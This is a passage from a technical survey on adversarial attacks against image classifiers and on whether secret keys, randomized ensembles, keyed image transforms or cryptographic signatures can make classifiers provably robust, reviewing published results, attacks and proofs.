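Dbouk and Shanbhag, in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that these gains came from a weak test. The standard attack followed the gradient of the average error over all the classifiers. Suppose there are two classifiers and the attacker may move an input by a distance of 1. Moving 0.9 to the right fools the first, and moving 0.9 upwards fools the second. The averaged gradient points diagonally, and a diagonal move of length 1 goes only 0.71 in each direction, so it fools neither classifier. A move straight to the right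 would have fooled the ensemble half the time.

Their own attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers one at a time. For each classifier, it estimates the smallest change that would fool it, adds this to the change found so far and scales the result to fit the size limit. It keeps the new change only if the ensemble's average accuracy doesn't rise. For neural networks, it treats each classifier as linear near the current image and repeats the process in small steps.

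On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 out of 255, a randomised pair of small networks had 61.1 per cent accuracy under the standard attack but only 40.7 per cent under ARC. A single adversarially trained network of the same kind had 45.7 per cent. The pair did best under ARC when the defender always chose its first network, which was that same single network, so choosing at random did not help. An ensemble of three networks trained to have different weaknesses fell from 43.4 to 14.9 per cent.

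Choosing a classifier at random has another weakness if attackers can resubmit an image. Suppose an altered image fools only one of the classifiers, which the server chooses 10 per cent of the time. An attacker who submits the image 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of getting the wrong label at least once. Resubmitting doesn't help against the hidden code, because an image that fails to fool the classifier once will always fail.

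### What secrecy is worth

Keeping the weights secret clearly helps. The undefended network in Mahmood and colleagues' study still classified 25.9 per cent of altered images correctly, whereas attackers with full access usually reduce such networks to about zero accuracy. But any classifier on a server can have this protection. The output-code ensemble did no better than the undefended network, so its code added little beyond the benefit of hiding the weights. The code in that test was public, and nobody has run the same test with a secret one. But the attacker didn't use the code, so hiding it probably would not have changed much.

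How long secrecy lasts depends on where the classifier runs. Suya and colleagues distinguish several situations. A malware writer may be unable to query the victim's detector before the attack. A public server can limit queries or charge for them. At the other extreme, a company may ship its model encrypted inside a protected part of the customer's processor. The weights stay secret, but the customer can submit as many queries as the hardware can handle. A hidden code is best suited to the first situation, where the proof for the ensemble applies in full.

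The owner also has to be careful about what the server returns. Many services return a confidence score with each label, and the guarded ensemble could naturally use the distance to the nearest codeword. An attacker who saw this distance after each query could work out how many classifiers disagreed with the current label, and so could track progress long before the label changed.

Suya and colleagues also describe hybrid attacks, which use a substitute model to find a promising starting point and then improve it with queries. Such an attack would be well suited to targeting the guarded ensemble, because the attacker could start from an alteration that works on its own random-code ensemble and use queries only to adapt it to the hidden classifiers.

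If the code leaks but the weights don't, the attacker can use the owner's splits instead of random ones and check the codewords to see which classifiers it needs to flip. The owner's only remaining protection is any difference between the attacker's copies and the original classifiers caused by random choices in training, and the security proof doesn't cover this protection.

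## Can each model be given its own secret key by scrambling the images?

The owner of an ensemble can give each model its own key by scrambling all its images with a secret rule and training it on the results. An image key hides the form in which images reach the network and leaves the labels unchanged, whereas the hidden code hides how the classes are split. These models resist many gradient attacks by people who don't know the key. But no one has proved them secure, and attackers have defeated several versions without learning the key.

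### One permutation per classifier

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) proposes placing a secret transformation P in front of a network f, so that the classifier computes f(P(x, k)) for an image x and a key k. The attacker may know the network's design and the training data, but not k or the scrambled image. Each self-driving car's classifier, for example, could have its own key.

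In their tests, P shuffled the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, which allows about 10^1930 keys. Three versions of a strong optimisation attack raised an ordinary network's error rate from 1 per cent to essentially 100 per cent, but raised the keyed network's only from 3 per cent to between 9 and 15 per cent. The attacks were apparently computed on the ordinary network, so the tests measured how well they transferred to the keyed one.

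Shuffling doesn't remove adversarial examples. It moves colour values around without altering them, so changing each value of the original image by at most 8 also changes each value of the scrambled image by at most 8. Anyone who knows the key can compute the gradient for the scrambled image and put its entries back in the original order.

### Shuffling within blocks

Convolutional networks rely on patterns among neighbouring pixels, which a shuffle of the whole image destroys. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, report that it cut accuracy on natural images to 65.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 10.0 per cent on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They instead divided each image into blocks of M by M pixels, left the blocks in place and applied the same secret rule inside each one. They tried three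 rules:

- Pixel shuffling rearranges the block's 3M² colour values. They had introduced this rule a few months earlier in *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020).
- Bit flipping replaces half of the values v, at secret positions, with 255 − v. Measured from mid-grey, this reverses their sign.
- FFX encryption replaces half of the values using a small cipher that turns numbers from 0 to 255 into numbers from 0 to 999.

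The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for an attacker who has the network's weights and runs projected gradient descent with a wrong key. The undefended network was 95.5 per cent accurate on natural images.

| Block size M | Shuffling: natural accuracy | Shuffling: attack success | Flipping: natural accuracy | Flipping: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5% | 9.8% | 95.3% | 9.6% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 3.3% | 93.4% | 4.6% |
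| 8 | 85.1% | 4.0% | 91.5% | 84.3% |
| 16 | 76.2% | 3.4% | 92.7% | 99.0% |

The number of possible keys is a poor measure of security here. Bit flipping has only 924 possible keys at block size M = 2 and more than 10^229 at M = 16, yet the attack works ten times as often at M = 16.

### Finding the key, or doing without it

In a scrambled-image classifier, a key that is almost right may work nearly as well as the right one, whereas in a good cipher it is as useless as any other wrong key. An attacker who has the classifier's weights can also measure how close a guess is. AprilPyone and Kiya simulated this by starting with a random key, swapping two of its positions at a time and keeping each swap that made the network more accurate on a batch of images. For bit flipping with M = 4, there are about 32 trillion keys, but ten rounds of swaps require only about 11,000 accuracy checks. The attack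 then succeeded on 77.8 per cent of images, compared with less than 4 per cent for both pixel shuffling and FFX encryption.

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) broke pixel shuffling two years later in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*. They replaced the secret scramble with a small trainable function h, kept the weights of the stolen classifier f fixed, and adjusted h until f(h(x)) gave the correct labels on the public training images. They then ran ordinary gradient attacks through h and f together and submitted the altered images to the real classifier. The real classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.0 per cent to zero, although the attack never recovered the key.

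Taran and colleagues had foreseen that an attacker might train a "bypass", but argued that the attacker would need to observe the scrambled images to do so. Rusu and colleagues needed only the weights and labelled training data. Their attack therefore doesn't work against a server that keeps its weights secret, but AprilPyone and Kiya had explicitly considered attackers who steal the weights.

Rusu and colleagues also designed a more complicated transformation, which fits a tiny neural network to each image and uses that network's internal values as the classifier's input. The key is the 64-bit seed for the random choices in the fitting. The classifier was 81.9 per cent accurate on adversarial examples made using an undefended network, but only 35.3 per cent accurate under the bypass attack. They did not claim that the classifier was robust.

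An attacker without the weights can guess a key, train a substitute model on images scrambled with it and try a transfer attack. AprilPyone and Kiya found that this fooled their pixel-shuffling model on only 5.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. But *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) later reported that, on ImageNet, the earlier kind of keyed model was only 10.1 per cent accurate against an attacker who trained with a guessed key. This is possibly because the ImageNet models started from public weights, which could make networks with different keys more alike.

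MaungMaung and colleagues proposed a replacement that retrains only the first and last layers of a public network on scrambled images. It remained 70.7 per cent accurate under the guessed-key attack, compared with 72.0 per cent on natural images. The attack's success rate rose from 8.5 per cent with one guessed key to 14.8 per cent when the attacker prepared five and attacked them together. The researchers didn't report results for more than five keys.

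### From one key to an ensemble

Query attacks don't need the key, just as they didn't need the hidden code. Three attacks that use the server's confidence scores fooled a single pixel-shuffling model on at least 98.9 per cent of images, according to AprilPyone and Kiya's 2020 paper *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-Based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense*. Shuffling the whole image did no better, even though it greatly reduced accuracy.

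In the proposed defence, nine models with different keys vote on the label. The ensemble was 95.6 per cent accurate on natural images, and the three attacks succeeded less than 9 per cent of the time. However, the server returned confidence scores from only one of the nine models, so the attacks were optimising against a model with a single vote. When all nine models used the smallest blocks, one of the attacks still succeeded on 58.3 per cent of images.

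Later work confirmed that voting isn't enough when the attacker sees the whole ensemble's scores. Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024), in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, therefore changed which models contribute to each answer. A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers before comparing them. The owner sets up N of these networks, called sub-models:

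1. Draw N secret permutations of 768 positions, one for each sub-model.
2. Enlarge the training images to 224 by 224 pixels and cut them into 196 blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, the same size as the network's patches. Each block contains 768 colour values.
3. For each key, rearrange the values in every block with that key's permutation, and continue training a public vision transformer on the scrambled images.

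To classify an image, the server does the following:

1. Scramble the image N times, once with each key, and run each copy through its own sub-model.
2. Pick S of the N outputs at random, with S between 3 and N.
3. Average those S outputs and return the result.

The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The gradient attack is an automatically tuned form of projected gradient descent. The Square attack changes random square regions and uses the returned scores to decide which changes to keep.

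| Classifier | Natural images | Gradient attack | Square attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary vision transformer | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| One keyed vision transformer | 97.7% | 93.8% | 0.4% |
| Four keyed, always all used | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.5% |
| Four keyed, three or four used | 98.2% | 98.2% | 76.5% |
| Five keyed, three to five used | 98.2% | 98.2% | 80.1% |

On ImageNet, with half the perturbation budget, the random ensemble of four was 79.8 per cent accurate on natural images and 67.0 per cent accurate under the Square attack. The fixed ensemble fell to 7.4 per cent.

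The gradient column shows only that an attacker without the keys was following the wrong gradients. Adversarial examples were still common, since the Square attack found them for nearly every image when the ensemble was fixed. The random ensemble's extra protection comes entirely from the random selection.

That selection is a weak defence with four sub-models, because there are only five possible groups (the full set and the four sets of three). If the server chooses three or four sub-models with equal probability, half of its answers come from the full set. An attacker could submit each image 20 times and take the scores that appear most often. These would nearly always be the scores of the fixed ensemble, which the Square attack had already beaten. The standard Square attack used in these tests doesn't repeat queries this way.

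Iijima and colleagues report that their ensemble had 76.3 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, compared with 71.1 per cent for the best entry they list from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. Both figures come from the same suite of attacks, but the ranked models have no secret key and face attackers who know everything about them, so the comparison favours the keyed ensemble.

### When keys leak

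An ensemble with several keys should remain secure if one key leaks. Iijima, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Enhanced Security against Adversarial Examples Using a Random Ensemble*, using four sub-models and a gradient attack. The 2024 paper repeated the test for the random ensemble. Neither paper reports a result for three leaked keys.

| Leaked keys (of 4) | Attack success, fixed ensemble (2023) | Attack success, random ensemble (2023) | Accuracy under attack, random ensemble (2024) |
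|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 98.2% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.7% | 95.7% |
| 2 | 97.3% | 71.7% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.3% |

One leaked key does almost no harm, but two are enough to defeat the ensemble on most images. A simple calculation roughly reproduces the 72 per cent success rate. This assumes that the server uses all four sub-models half of the time and a trio the other half. When it uses all four, an attack with two leaked keys succeeds about 97 per cent of the time, as it does against the fixed ensemble. When it uses a trio, two of the four possible trios contain both compromised sub-models. If the attack succeeds against exactly those trios, its overall success rate is 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 74 per cent.

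The benefit of separate keys also depends on the keys not all leaking at once. The server needs all four to answer a query, so someone who breaks into it may well find all of them. An attacker who stole the weights could also try to train a bypass for each sub-model. Rusu and colleagues tested their bypass on only one model, but if the method worked on all four, it would be equivalent to having every key.

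### A detector with secret bits

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) uses a secret to flag altered images instead of classifying them. Its detector rounds the digits of each pixel value up or down to the next prime number, and a secret bit for each position decides the direction. With two digits, for example, 0.38 becomes 0.37 or 0.41. The detector then compares the image's neighbours in this rounded form with its neighbours in an ordinary network's internal features, and flags the image if the two disagree.

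The detector was more than 95 per cent accurate on 12 of 13 kinds of attack. When the attacker knew the design but not the bits and tried to avoid a mismatch, detection fell to between 84 and 90 per cent on three datasets of small images.

The secret bits can hardly explain much of that. With four digits, the setting in the paper's numerical examples, neighbouring primes are never more than 0.0036 apart and usually much closer, while the attacker's usual budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. An attacker who guesses every bit wrongly therefore still works with almost the same rounded image. The paper's guarantees rest on assumptions about the geometry of images and network features, and don't depend on the bits being hard to find.

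### Why "encryption" is the wrong word

Many of these papers call the scrambled images encrypted, but encryption normally comes with a precise claim about what an attacker can learn. Shuffling the values within each block preserves the block's position and the average of all its values, so a scrambled photograph still shows which areas are light and which are dark. FFX encryption contains a cipher, but it acts as a fixed table with 256 entries. AprilPyone and Kiya let their attacker assume any password for it, reasoning that the password doesn't matter.

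A stronger cipher wouldn't supply the missing proof either. A reduction would have to show that anyone who fools the classifier could break the cipher. But the Square attack fools the classifier without revealing anything about the key, and the bypass attack requires only a good enough imitation of the scramble.

### A filter for which a key does work

Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, proved that a keyed transformation of the input can protect a Bloom filter, which is simpler than a classifier. A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set, such as a mail server's list of approved senders. It always answers "yes" for members. For any non-member chosen in advance, it wrongly answers "yes" with probability at most ε.

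A spammer who can see which messages get through may succeed at a rate above ε by choosing addresses adaptively. In Naor and Yogev's security game, the attacker chooses the set, then submits adaptive queries, and wins by naming a new non-member that gets a "yes".

Their wrapper uses a pseudorandom permutation, a keyed rule that rearranges the set of all possible inputs. No efficient program that submits inputs and sees the outputs can distinguish it from a completely random rearrangement. (Pixel shuffling, by contrast, only rearranges positions within one image.) The server applies the permutation to every address before storing it and again before looking one up. The proof has two steps:

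1. Imagine that the permutation is completely random. A new address then goes to a random unused place, whatever the attacker has learned from earlier answers. It gets a wrong "yes" with probability at most ε.
2. Suppose the attacker does noticeably better against the real, keyed permutation. A program could then play the whole game and check who wins, and this would distinguish the keyed permutation from a random one. By assumption, no efficient program can do that.

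The wrapper works for any Bloom filter, allows any polynomial number of queries and needs extra memory only for the key. It stays secure even if the attacker reads everything in the filter's memory except the key. By contrast, the pixel-shuffling classifier's accuracy fell to zero once Rusu and colleagues had its weights.

Naor and Yogev also proved that some cryptography is unavoidable, because if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient attacker can defeat every Bloom filter that saves a meaningful amount of memory. The attacker submits random addresses, records the answers, and finds a set of addresses and random choices that would have produced those answers. With enough answers, a filter built from that set and those choices closely imitates the real one, so its false positives are usually false positives for the real one too. This is a transfer attack with a substitute model, and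 one-way functions can make the substitute too hard to find.

Against attackers with unlimited computing time, Naor and Yogev's filter needs extra memory roughly in proportion to the number of queries. The random-code ensemble similarly needs more classifiers for each additional query to keep its guarantee.

### Images have to stay similar

A Bloom filter can use such a strong scramble because it doesn't need to preserve any similarity between addresses. An image classifier has to give the same label to thousands of different frogs, and a robust one has to give the same label to a frog picture and every slightly altered copy. A pseudorandom permutation of all possible images would map two pictures that differ in one colour value to unrelated outputs.

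Adapting the Bloom filter proof shows that training would then fail. If the permutation were random, a new frog picture would become a random unused image with no connection to the frogs in the training set. No training method could beat guessing, which is right 10 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10. If an efficient method did noticeably better with the keyed permutation, its accuracy could be used to tell that permutation from a random one, and the Bloom filter is secure only because no efficient method can do this.

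The keyed vision transformers are close to the opposite extreme. Their first layer multiplies the list b of 768 values in each patch by a table of weights W. If a key rearranges b into Pb, a first layer with weights WP⁻¹ gives the same result, since WP⁻¹Pb = Wb. So every ordinary vision transformer has a keyed counterpart that gives the same answer to every image and therefore has the same adversarial examples. Training on scrambled images doesn't usually produce exactly that counterpart, but the scrambling doesn't prevent it.

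## Can robustness rest on a standard cryptographic assumption?

Robustness can rest on a standard cryptographic assumption, but so far only for tasks in which every input carries extra data. Garg and colleagues leave the image readable and attach a digital signature to it, so they avoid the conflict between scrambling images strongly and recognising similar ones. Their wrapper contains one base classifier and no secret. If nobody can forge the signatures efficiently, an attacker with limited computing power can't make the classifier err noticeably more often than it does without an attack.

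### Signing one image with one key

The wrapper needs only a one-time signature scheme, which has to be secure only when each private key signs a single message. Leslie Lamport published a simple one in 1979 that works with any one-way function f. To sign one bit, the signer first draws two random strings, s₀ and s₁, keeps them private and publishes f(s₀) and f(s₁). The signer then reveals s₀ to sign a 0 or s₁ to sign a 1, and anyone can check the signature by applying f. To forge a signature on a 1 after seeing s₀, an attacker has to find a string that f maps to f(s₁), which means reversing f.

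A black-and-white image with 784 pixels needs 784 such pairs, and an attacker who changes even one pixel has to reverse f once. With 256-bit strings, the signature takes about 200,000 bits and the public key twice that. Newer schemes are far more compact. Ed25519, for example, has 512-bit signatures and 256-bit public keys, but it relies on a more specific assumption than the existence of one-way functions.

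### The construction

Construction 7 in the preprint, which is Construction 5 in the published version, starts from any classification task and any base classifier h for it. Let α be the ordinary error rate of h. Four steps produce an input for the new task:

1. Draw a labelled example (x, y) from the original task.
2. Generate a fresh private signing key sk and the matching public key vk.
3. Sign x with sk to get the signature σ.
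4. Encode vk with an error-correcting code as a longer string [vk], and output (x, σ, [vk]) with the label y.

The private key is not part of the output, and nobody needs it again. To classify an input, the wrapper does the following:

1. Decode the last part of the input to recover vk.
2. Use vk to check whether σ is a valid signature on x.
3. If it is, return h(x). Otherwise return the abstain symbol ★.

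Let [vk] be n bits long. The code can correct flips in a fixed share e of these bits, such as a tenth. Every untouched input passes the check, so the new classifier hₙ has the same ordinary error rate α as h.

### Why each input has its own encoded key

A simpler design would use one key pair for the whole task. Garg and colleagues reject it for two reasons. First, someone would have to give the public key to the learner, who normally receives only labelled examples. If outside information were allowed, the task's designer could give the learner a robust classifier instead. Second, only the holder of the private key could create new examples, but the attacker in the security game can draw as many as it likes. With fresh keys, anyone can create examples.

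Fresh keys also stop an attacker from reusing signatures. Under a shared key, the attacker could sample a signed picture of a truck and substitute it for a signed picture of a frog. If the perturbation budget covered the swap, the attacker would win without forging a signature.

But because the public key is attached to the input, an attacker could generate its own key pair, sign an adversarial example with the new private key, and overwrite the attached public key. Two random 256-bit keys differ in about 128 bits, so this would take few changes and almost no computation. The encoding prevents this attack because the decoder recovers the original key unless the attacker flips more than en bits.

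A good code spreads each key bit over much of the string. If any two codewords differ in at least 2,001 places, the decoder can correct any 1,000 flips. Repeating the key gives much weaker protection. A 10,000-bit string has room for 39 copies of a 256-bit key, so an attacker could flip the same key bit in 20 copies and make a majority vote return a different key.

### Why a limited attacker fails

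Theorem 8 covers attackers of polynomial size s(n) who may change up to en bits anywhere in the input. It guarantees that

AdvRisk_{en,s(n)}(hₙ) ≤ α + negl(n).

The proof turns an attacker A into a forger. The forger works as follows:

1. Draw a labelled example (x, y) from the original task and ask the signer for a signature on x.
2. Receive σ and vk, encode vk, and give A the input (x, σ, [vk]) with its label y.
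3. Answer A's queries by running hₙ, and create any further examples A asks for by generating new keys.
4. When A returns an altered input, output its picture x′ and its signature σ′.

Suppose A wins. It has changed at most en bits, so the decoder still recovers vk. The classifier didn't abstain, so σ′ is a valid signature on x′ under that key. If x′ = x, the classifier returned h(x), and A can have won only because h was already wrong about the original picture, which happens with probability α. If x′ differs from x, the forger has a valid signature on a picture that the signer never signed, which by assumption happens with negligible probability. Adding the two probabilities gives the bound.

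The forger has to run h and draw examples efficiently. If it can't, the signature scheme must remain secure even against forgers that get help with both.

The forger has a complete description of hₙ, so it could also give A the whole classifier. The guarantee therefore extends to attackers with white-box access, unlike the random-code ensemble's guarantee. It also holds no matter how easily gradient attacks can fool h.

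### Why an unlimited attacker succeeds

Suppose changing b bits of x is enough to fool h. An unlimited attacker makes those changes and then tries every possible signature until one passes the check. A valid one must exist, because the signer could have signed the altered picture too. Overwriting the old signature changes at most ℓ(n) bits, where ℓ(n) is the signature's length. The theorem states the result as

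AdvRisk_{b+ℓ(n)}(hₙ) ≥ AdvRisk_b(h).

The wrapper raises the budget this attacker needs by at most the length of one signature. Garg and colleagues want the signature to be short so that the gap between what the two kinds of attacker can do is wide. But it can't be too short, because an attacker can guess an ℓ-bit signature in at most 2^ℓ tries. A length of (log₂ n)² bits is enough to make this maximum, n^(log₂ n), grow faster than any fixed power of n.

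Signatures this short require the stronger assumption that some one-way functions take exponential time to invert. The guarantee against limited attackers doesn't need short signatures, so ordinary one-way functions are enough for that half of the theorem.

### An example with 11,296 bits

Suppose an input consists of a black-and-white digit of 784 pixels, a 512-bit signature, and a 256-bit key stored in 10,000 bits by an error-correcting code. The code can correct 1,000 flipped bits, and the attacker may flip any 1,000 of the input's 11,296 bits. Suppose also that flipping ten well-chosen pixels fools the base classifier.

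| Attack | Bits changed | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the ten pixels | 10 | Abstain |
| Draw a different digit (200 pixels) and guess a signature | About 456 | Abstain |
| Flip the ten pixels and forge a signature by exhaustive search | About 266 | Wrong label |
| Flip the ten pixels, sign with a new key and install that key | About 4,270 | Wrong label, but over the budget |

An attacker with limited computing power can even replace the whole image. Inverting every pixel takes 784 flips and leaves 216 for the signature, but the attacker has no efficient way to find a signature that fits. The third attack stays within the flip budget but may take up to 2^512 tries. The fourth takes almost no computing and fails only because the codewords of two unrelated keys differ in about 5,000 places, and the attacker has to flip about 4,000 of them before the decoder outputs the new key.

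The theorem limits how many bits an attacker can change, but the idea also works with the usual limit for photographs, a change of at most 8 out of 255 per colour value. The wrapper could store each bit of the signature and key as an extra pixel that is either black or white. No allowed change turns one into the other, so the key wouldn't need an error-correcting code. An attacker would have to find another allowed version of the picture that fits the existing signature. A CIFAR-10 image has about 10^3780 allowed versions, and there are only about 10^154 possible 512-bit signatures, so an average signature fits about 10^3626 versions. An attacker with unlimited computing power could almost certainly find one that fools h, but for a computationally limited attacker, finding any of them would amount to forgery.

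### A construction that never abstains

Garg and colleagues offer Construction 13 for a classifier that must always give a label. Each input contains an encoded message x, an encoded fresh key and n copies of a string σ. The label y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The string σ is a valid signature on x if y = 1, and a random string that is not a valid signature if y = 0. The classifier decodes the message and key, checks all n copies of σ, and returns 1 if at least one is valid.

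To change the answer from 1 to 0, an attacker has to invalidate every copy of the signature, which takes at least n flips, more than the en allowed. If the message were not encoded, a single flip in x would invalidate all the copies at once. To change the answer from 0 to 1, the attacker needs one valid signature and hasn't been shown any.

For every input labelled 0, an attacker with unlimited computing power can find a valid signature by exhaustive search and write it over one of the copies. Theorem 14 therefore gives an ordinary error rate of zero, a negligible risk against computationally limited attackers and a risk of at least 1/2 against unlimited ones.

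Construction 13 is not a wrapper, because it has no base classifier. The label depends on whether the input contains a valid signature and may be unrelated to the message, so whoever creates the input must already know the label. For example, if the labels were "frog" and "not a frog", someone would have to label each photograph before the classifier received it. The construction also makes inputs much larger. With n = 10,000 and 512-bit signatures, it uses 5.12 million bits for the signature copies alone to protect a one-bit label.

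*Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2022) avoids abstaining more neatly. The label is a random bit b, and the input contains b and a signature on b, encoded together with a Reed–Solomon code. An ordinary decoder returns one answer and fails if too many symbols are corrupted. The classifier instead uses a list decoder, which tolerates more errors because it may return several candidates. It then checks the signature on each candidate and returns the bit whose signature is valid. If the message makes up 16 per cent of the codeword's length, ordinary decoding can correct errors in up to 42 per cent of the symbols, while list decoding can handle up to 60 per cent.

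An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge a signature on the opposite bit, encode the bit and signature together, and copy half of the resulting symbols into the input. Both bits then appear on the list with valid signatures, so the classifier can't determine which is the original.

The 2022 paper is mainly about model size. Its inputs also contain a second copy of b, which a classifier can recover only if it has stored a long string P. A model that stores P can withstand even attackers with unlimited computing power. If attackers' computing power is limited, a classifier that checks signatures needs no learned parameters. The cryptographic assumption thus replaces a large model, though again in a task where every input already contains its label.

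### Checking where an image came from

The main objection to the signature wrapper is that it authenticates inputs and leaves the base classifier as fragile as before. The proof doesn't use the fact that h is a classifier, so the same wrapper would protect a spelling checker from altered text. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, likewise attribute the result to assumptions about how the data are generated and to the requirement that attackers supply a valid signature.

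Authentication is a poor substitute for robustness when images change for innocent reasons. Resizing, brightening or compressing a photograph of a frog alters many of its pixel values and invalidates the signature. A robust classifier should still recognise the frog, but the wrapper abstains.

The wrapper also can't protect against changes made before the input is signed. Suppose someone puts stickers on a stop sign so that a car's classifier mistakes it for another sign. The car's camera photographs the stop sign and gives the image a valid signature, but the base classifier still gives the wrong label.

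An attack is even easier for someone who supplies the whole input. In the security game, the attacker receives somebody else's signed picture and may change only a limited number of bits, including those of the key. But someone who uploads a photograph to a face-recognition service or a content filter controls the entire file, so they can compute an adversarial example, generate a new key pair and sign the result. The check then succeeds because it tests only whether the picture, signature and key belong together, not who made them.

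A practical version would have to accept only certain signers, such as particular makes of camera. That would bring back secret signing keys, which might leak from any of the cameras, and an attacker could submit an old signed photograph in place of a new one. The design could still be useful when a trusted camera sends images over an untrusted network, but engineers can check signatures before the images reach any classifier, as they already do with other kinds of data.

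### Codes without cryptography

Garg and colleagues don't discuss another objection. If the designer of a task may attach data to every input, an error-correcting code can provide the robustness without cryptography. In the example with 11,296 bits, a good code could instead store the 784-bit picture in 10,000 bits and correct any 1,000 flips. The classifier would recover the original picture exactly and return h(x).

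This design has a shorter input, never abstains on inputs within the budget, and has a risk of only α even against computationally unlimited attackers. The same is true of Construction 13 and the 2022 construction, where a long enough code could protect the label bit directly.

So these constructions show that the same classifier can be safe from one kind of attacker and defenceless against another, not that cryptography is the best way to protect such tasks. The designer creates this gap by deliberately leaving part of the input, such as the picture in Construction 7, unprotected by a code.

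The gap in Theorem 8 is also specific to the classifier hₙ, and another classifier for the same task might resist unlimited attackers too. To ensure that no efficient learning method can find such a classifier, Garg and colleagues apply the wrapper to tasks whose robust classifiers are too hard to learn, such as the tasks that Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) constructed in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*.

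### From an existence proof to natural images

Garg and colleagues anticipate the objection that their task is artificial, and reply that they set out only to prove that such a task exists. They also argue that the result offers some hope for natural tasks, because the number of ways to alter an input grows exponentially with its size, and a computationally limited attacker can try only a tiny fraction of them.

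The existence claim is sound, but the argument about natural tasks is weak, because attackers can use the gradient to find an alteration that works without trying them all. Forging a signature is hard because cryptographers designed signature schemes to give forgers no similar way to narrow the search.

Attacking neural networks can be hard in principle. Marro and Lombardi study networks built from sums, multiplications by constants and the function max(x, 0), which include many standard designs. They prove that deciding whether such a network has an adversarial example near a given input is NP-complete, so a method that was fast for every such network would imply P = NP. In the proof, they build a network that computes a logical formula, so finding an adversarial example means finding values that make the formula true.

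But this concerns the worst case, and nobody would train the networks in the proof to classify images. A defender needs attacks to be hard on nearly every image the classifier receives. Signature schemes offer this kind of hardness, because a forger fails for almost every key the signer might draw.

Attached cryptographic data can also help the attacker. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, show how to extend any classification task so that one attack fools every defender of limited size. In the simplest case there are two labels, 0 and 1, and the attack works like this:

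1. Every natural input consists of a picture x, a public encryption key and an encrypted 0.
2. By definition, the true label is the picture's usual label if the encrypted bit is 0, and the opposite label if it is 1. Natural inputs therefore keep their usual labels, and a learner can ignore the encrypted bit.
3. The attacker takes a natural input and replaces the encrypted 0 with an encryption of a random bit.

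A defender without the private key can't distinguish an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1. It therefore gets about half of the attacker's inputs wrong and can't flag them as suspicious. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Gluch et al., 2025) had already used fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, to build an attack on every efficient defender. The newer construction needs only ordinary public-key encryption.

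The designer can therefore make the same pictures easy or impossible to defend by choosing what to attach to them and how to define the labels. Results about such extended tasks are poor evidence about whether plain photographs can be defended.

Garg and colleagues left open whether effects of this kind occur in real-world problems, and their 2022 paper still called the question open. *Constructing Robust Classifiers Using Cryptographic Objects* (De, 2020), a master's dissertation at the Indian Statistical Institute, used cryptographic schemes to build classifiers and examined how their robustness depends on the attacker's budget. No published construction appears to base the robustness of a classifier for unmodified photographs on a standard cryptographic assumption.

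## When can hardness assumptions not help the defender?

Hardness assumptions cannot protect a classifier if a fast attack works against every classifier for the task. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gives such an attack for inputs whose coordinates are independent, such as strings of coin tosses. If the classifier errs on a constant fraction of natural inputs, the attack changes about √n of the n coordinates and almost always finds an input the classifier gets wrong. For some other tasks, a robust classifier exists but is too hard to learn, so hardness hurts the defender.

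### Errors are never far away

Suppose inputs are strings of 10,000 random bits, and a classifier errs on exactly those with at least 5,064 ones, which are about 10 per cent of all strings. The number of ones averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so 99 per cent of strings have at least 4,884 ones. Flipping at most 180 bits turns any of these into a string the classifier gets wrong.

Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. When there are many independent coordinates, every region that isn't tiny lies close to almost every point, so the classifier's designer can't avoid the problem by moving the errors. By a standard inequality, 99 per cent of strings are within about 260 changes of a misclassified one, whichever 10 per cent are misclassified.

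That only proves that adversarial examples exist. Finding one could still be as hard as finding an encryption key, and Mahloujifar and Mahmoody tested this hope.

### An attack borrowed from coin tossing

Their attack adapts an earlier attack on coin-tossing protocols, in which each of n participants sends a message and a public rule turns the messages into heads or tails. Kalai, Komargodski and Raz had shown that an adversary who corrupts about √n participants can almost fix the result. In the attack on a classifier, the input's coordinates replace the messages, and "heads" means that the classifier errs.

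The attacker goes through the coordinates in order. It keeps track of the probability of an error if the coordinates settled so far stay fixed and the rest are random. For each coordinate, it follows these rules:

1. If some value would raise this probability by at least a small amount τ, use that value.
2. Otherwise, if the original value would lower the probability by at least τ, replace it with the best available value.
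3. In all other cases, keep the original value.

The probability of an error starts at the ordinary error rate μ. It ends at 0 or 1, because the classifier is either right or wrong about the finished input. Each coordinate that the attacker leaves alone moves this probability by less than τ and doesn't lower it on average. By Azuma's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's for steps that may depend on earlier ones, these small moves add up to a fall of μ with probability at most exp(−μ²/2nτ²). If the probability of an error never falls to 0, it ends at 1 and the attack succeeds.

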